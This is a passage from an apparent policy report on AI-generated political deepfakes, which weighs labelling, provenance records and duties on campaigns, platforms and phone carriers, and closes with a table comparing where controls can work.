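Many campaigns did not tell viewers that their ads used AI. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them carried no disclosure, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The true share without disclosure could be higher, because undisclosed AI videos that look real are the hardest to find. Some of the undisclosed videos may not have broken any rule, since many laws cover only deceptive images of candidates.

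All of these figures measure exposure or the money spent on it, not the effect on votes. To estimate that effect, a campaign or platform would have to show an advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and not in others, then compare the results. Platforms already run tests of this kind for commercial advertisers. Without them, nobody can check a losing party's claim that deepfakes decided a close race.

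### Labels, provenance and rules for campaigns

The most common proposal is to label content made with AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required deployers to disclose deepfakes since August. The United States has no general federal rule, but 28 states had laws on political deepfakes by 2025. Google and Meta also require political advertisers to declare realistic AI content. Courts have struck down some state rules, including a California law on deceptive election content, for restricting free speech.

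Labels tell people that AI wrote a message, but may not make the message less persuasive. In 2025, Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and telling people that AI wrote them made no significant difference to this effect. It is sensible to be persuaded by a good argument, whoever wrote it. Labels are more useful on fake recordings, which deceive people about who is speaking.

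Partial labelling can also backfire. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning. If platforms labelled only the 30% of AI videos whose makers disclosed using AI, viewers might trust the other 70% more.

Under a standard called C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a signed provenance record of where a file came from and what has happened to it. Anyone can check whether somebody has altered the record, but screenshots and many websites remove it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it wasn't real.

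Provenance records are better for proving that something is genuine than for exposing fakes, because a missing record proves little. An election office could sign every video it publishes, so that a broadcaster can check a surprising announcement about polling hours before repeating it. For this to work, the office has to start signing before a crisis, and platforms have to keep the record attached. The platforms' duty is a good one to put into law, because a few large platforms could carry it out for millions of users without having to judge whether political claims are true.

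Federal law bars American broadcasters from censoring a candidate's own advertisements, so a station generally can't refuse one because it contains a deepfake, though it can refuse advertisements from outside groups. It is therefore better to place a duty on the campaign, which knows how it made the advertisement and has a legal name, a treasurer and a bank account. A regulator could require the campaign to keep the original files and list its advertisements made with AI in a public archive, although this would do nothing about anonymous accounts abroad.

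Telephone companies can help stop deceptive calls made with AI. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which had carried them, paid $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully. Penalizing Lingo may prevent more calls than fining the consultant, because anyone who tries this again will also need a telephone company to carry the calls.

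### Which features decide where control works

These cases differ in how many people can cause the harm, whether it depends on a physical step, and whether anyone can undo it. The table adds the bank's payments agent for comparison.

| | Engineered pathogen | False election video | Bank's payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could cause the harm | Few people now, perhaps many later | Almost anyone | The bank, or someone who misleads its agent |
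| What they depend on | DNA suppliers and a laboratory | An audience, often through a few platforms | The bank's payment system |
| Can anyone undo it? | No, once it spreads | Partly, if there is time | Often, if staff notice quickly |
| Most useful controls | Model safeguards, DNA screening, vaccines | Duties on campaigns and platforms, fast corrections | Payment caps and supervision of the bank |

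When only a few organisations have to act, a regulator can find and check each one. This is why rules for developers can work for closed frontier models and why screening is practical for 200 sellers of gene-length DNA. Rules for large platforms and registered campaigns could also work, though rules for every person who might post a video would not. Whether oversight is practical depends on how many organisations the harmful act has to go through, which can be small even when millions of people could attempt it.

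A physical step helps oversight because it takes time, leaves records and gives somebody a chance to refuse. Some digital steps do the same, such as a payment that has to go through a bank or a mass telephone campaign that has to go through a carrier. Copying a file or sending a private message usually involves no such step, so control has to come either before the model's release or from the people who receive the message.

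Irreversible harm justifies stopping people before they act, even if this also restricts innocent people, and it justifies several overlapping controls. Where people can repair the damage, lighter rules and quick correction are usually better. Harm to elections can be partly repaired. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 over suspected online manipulation, and the country voted again the following May. The new vote repaired the result, but many voters saw the annulment itself as an attack on democracy.

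A fake recording that spreads through private messages the night before a vote is especially hard to control, because almost anyone can send it, nothing physical has to move, and there is no time for a correction. An election office can still prepare by telling voters weeks earlier where it will publish official notices, and by arranging for local broadcasters to call a named official before they repeat anything that isn't in those notices.
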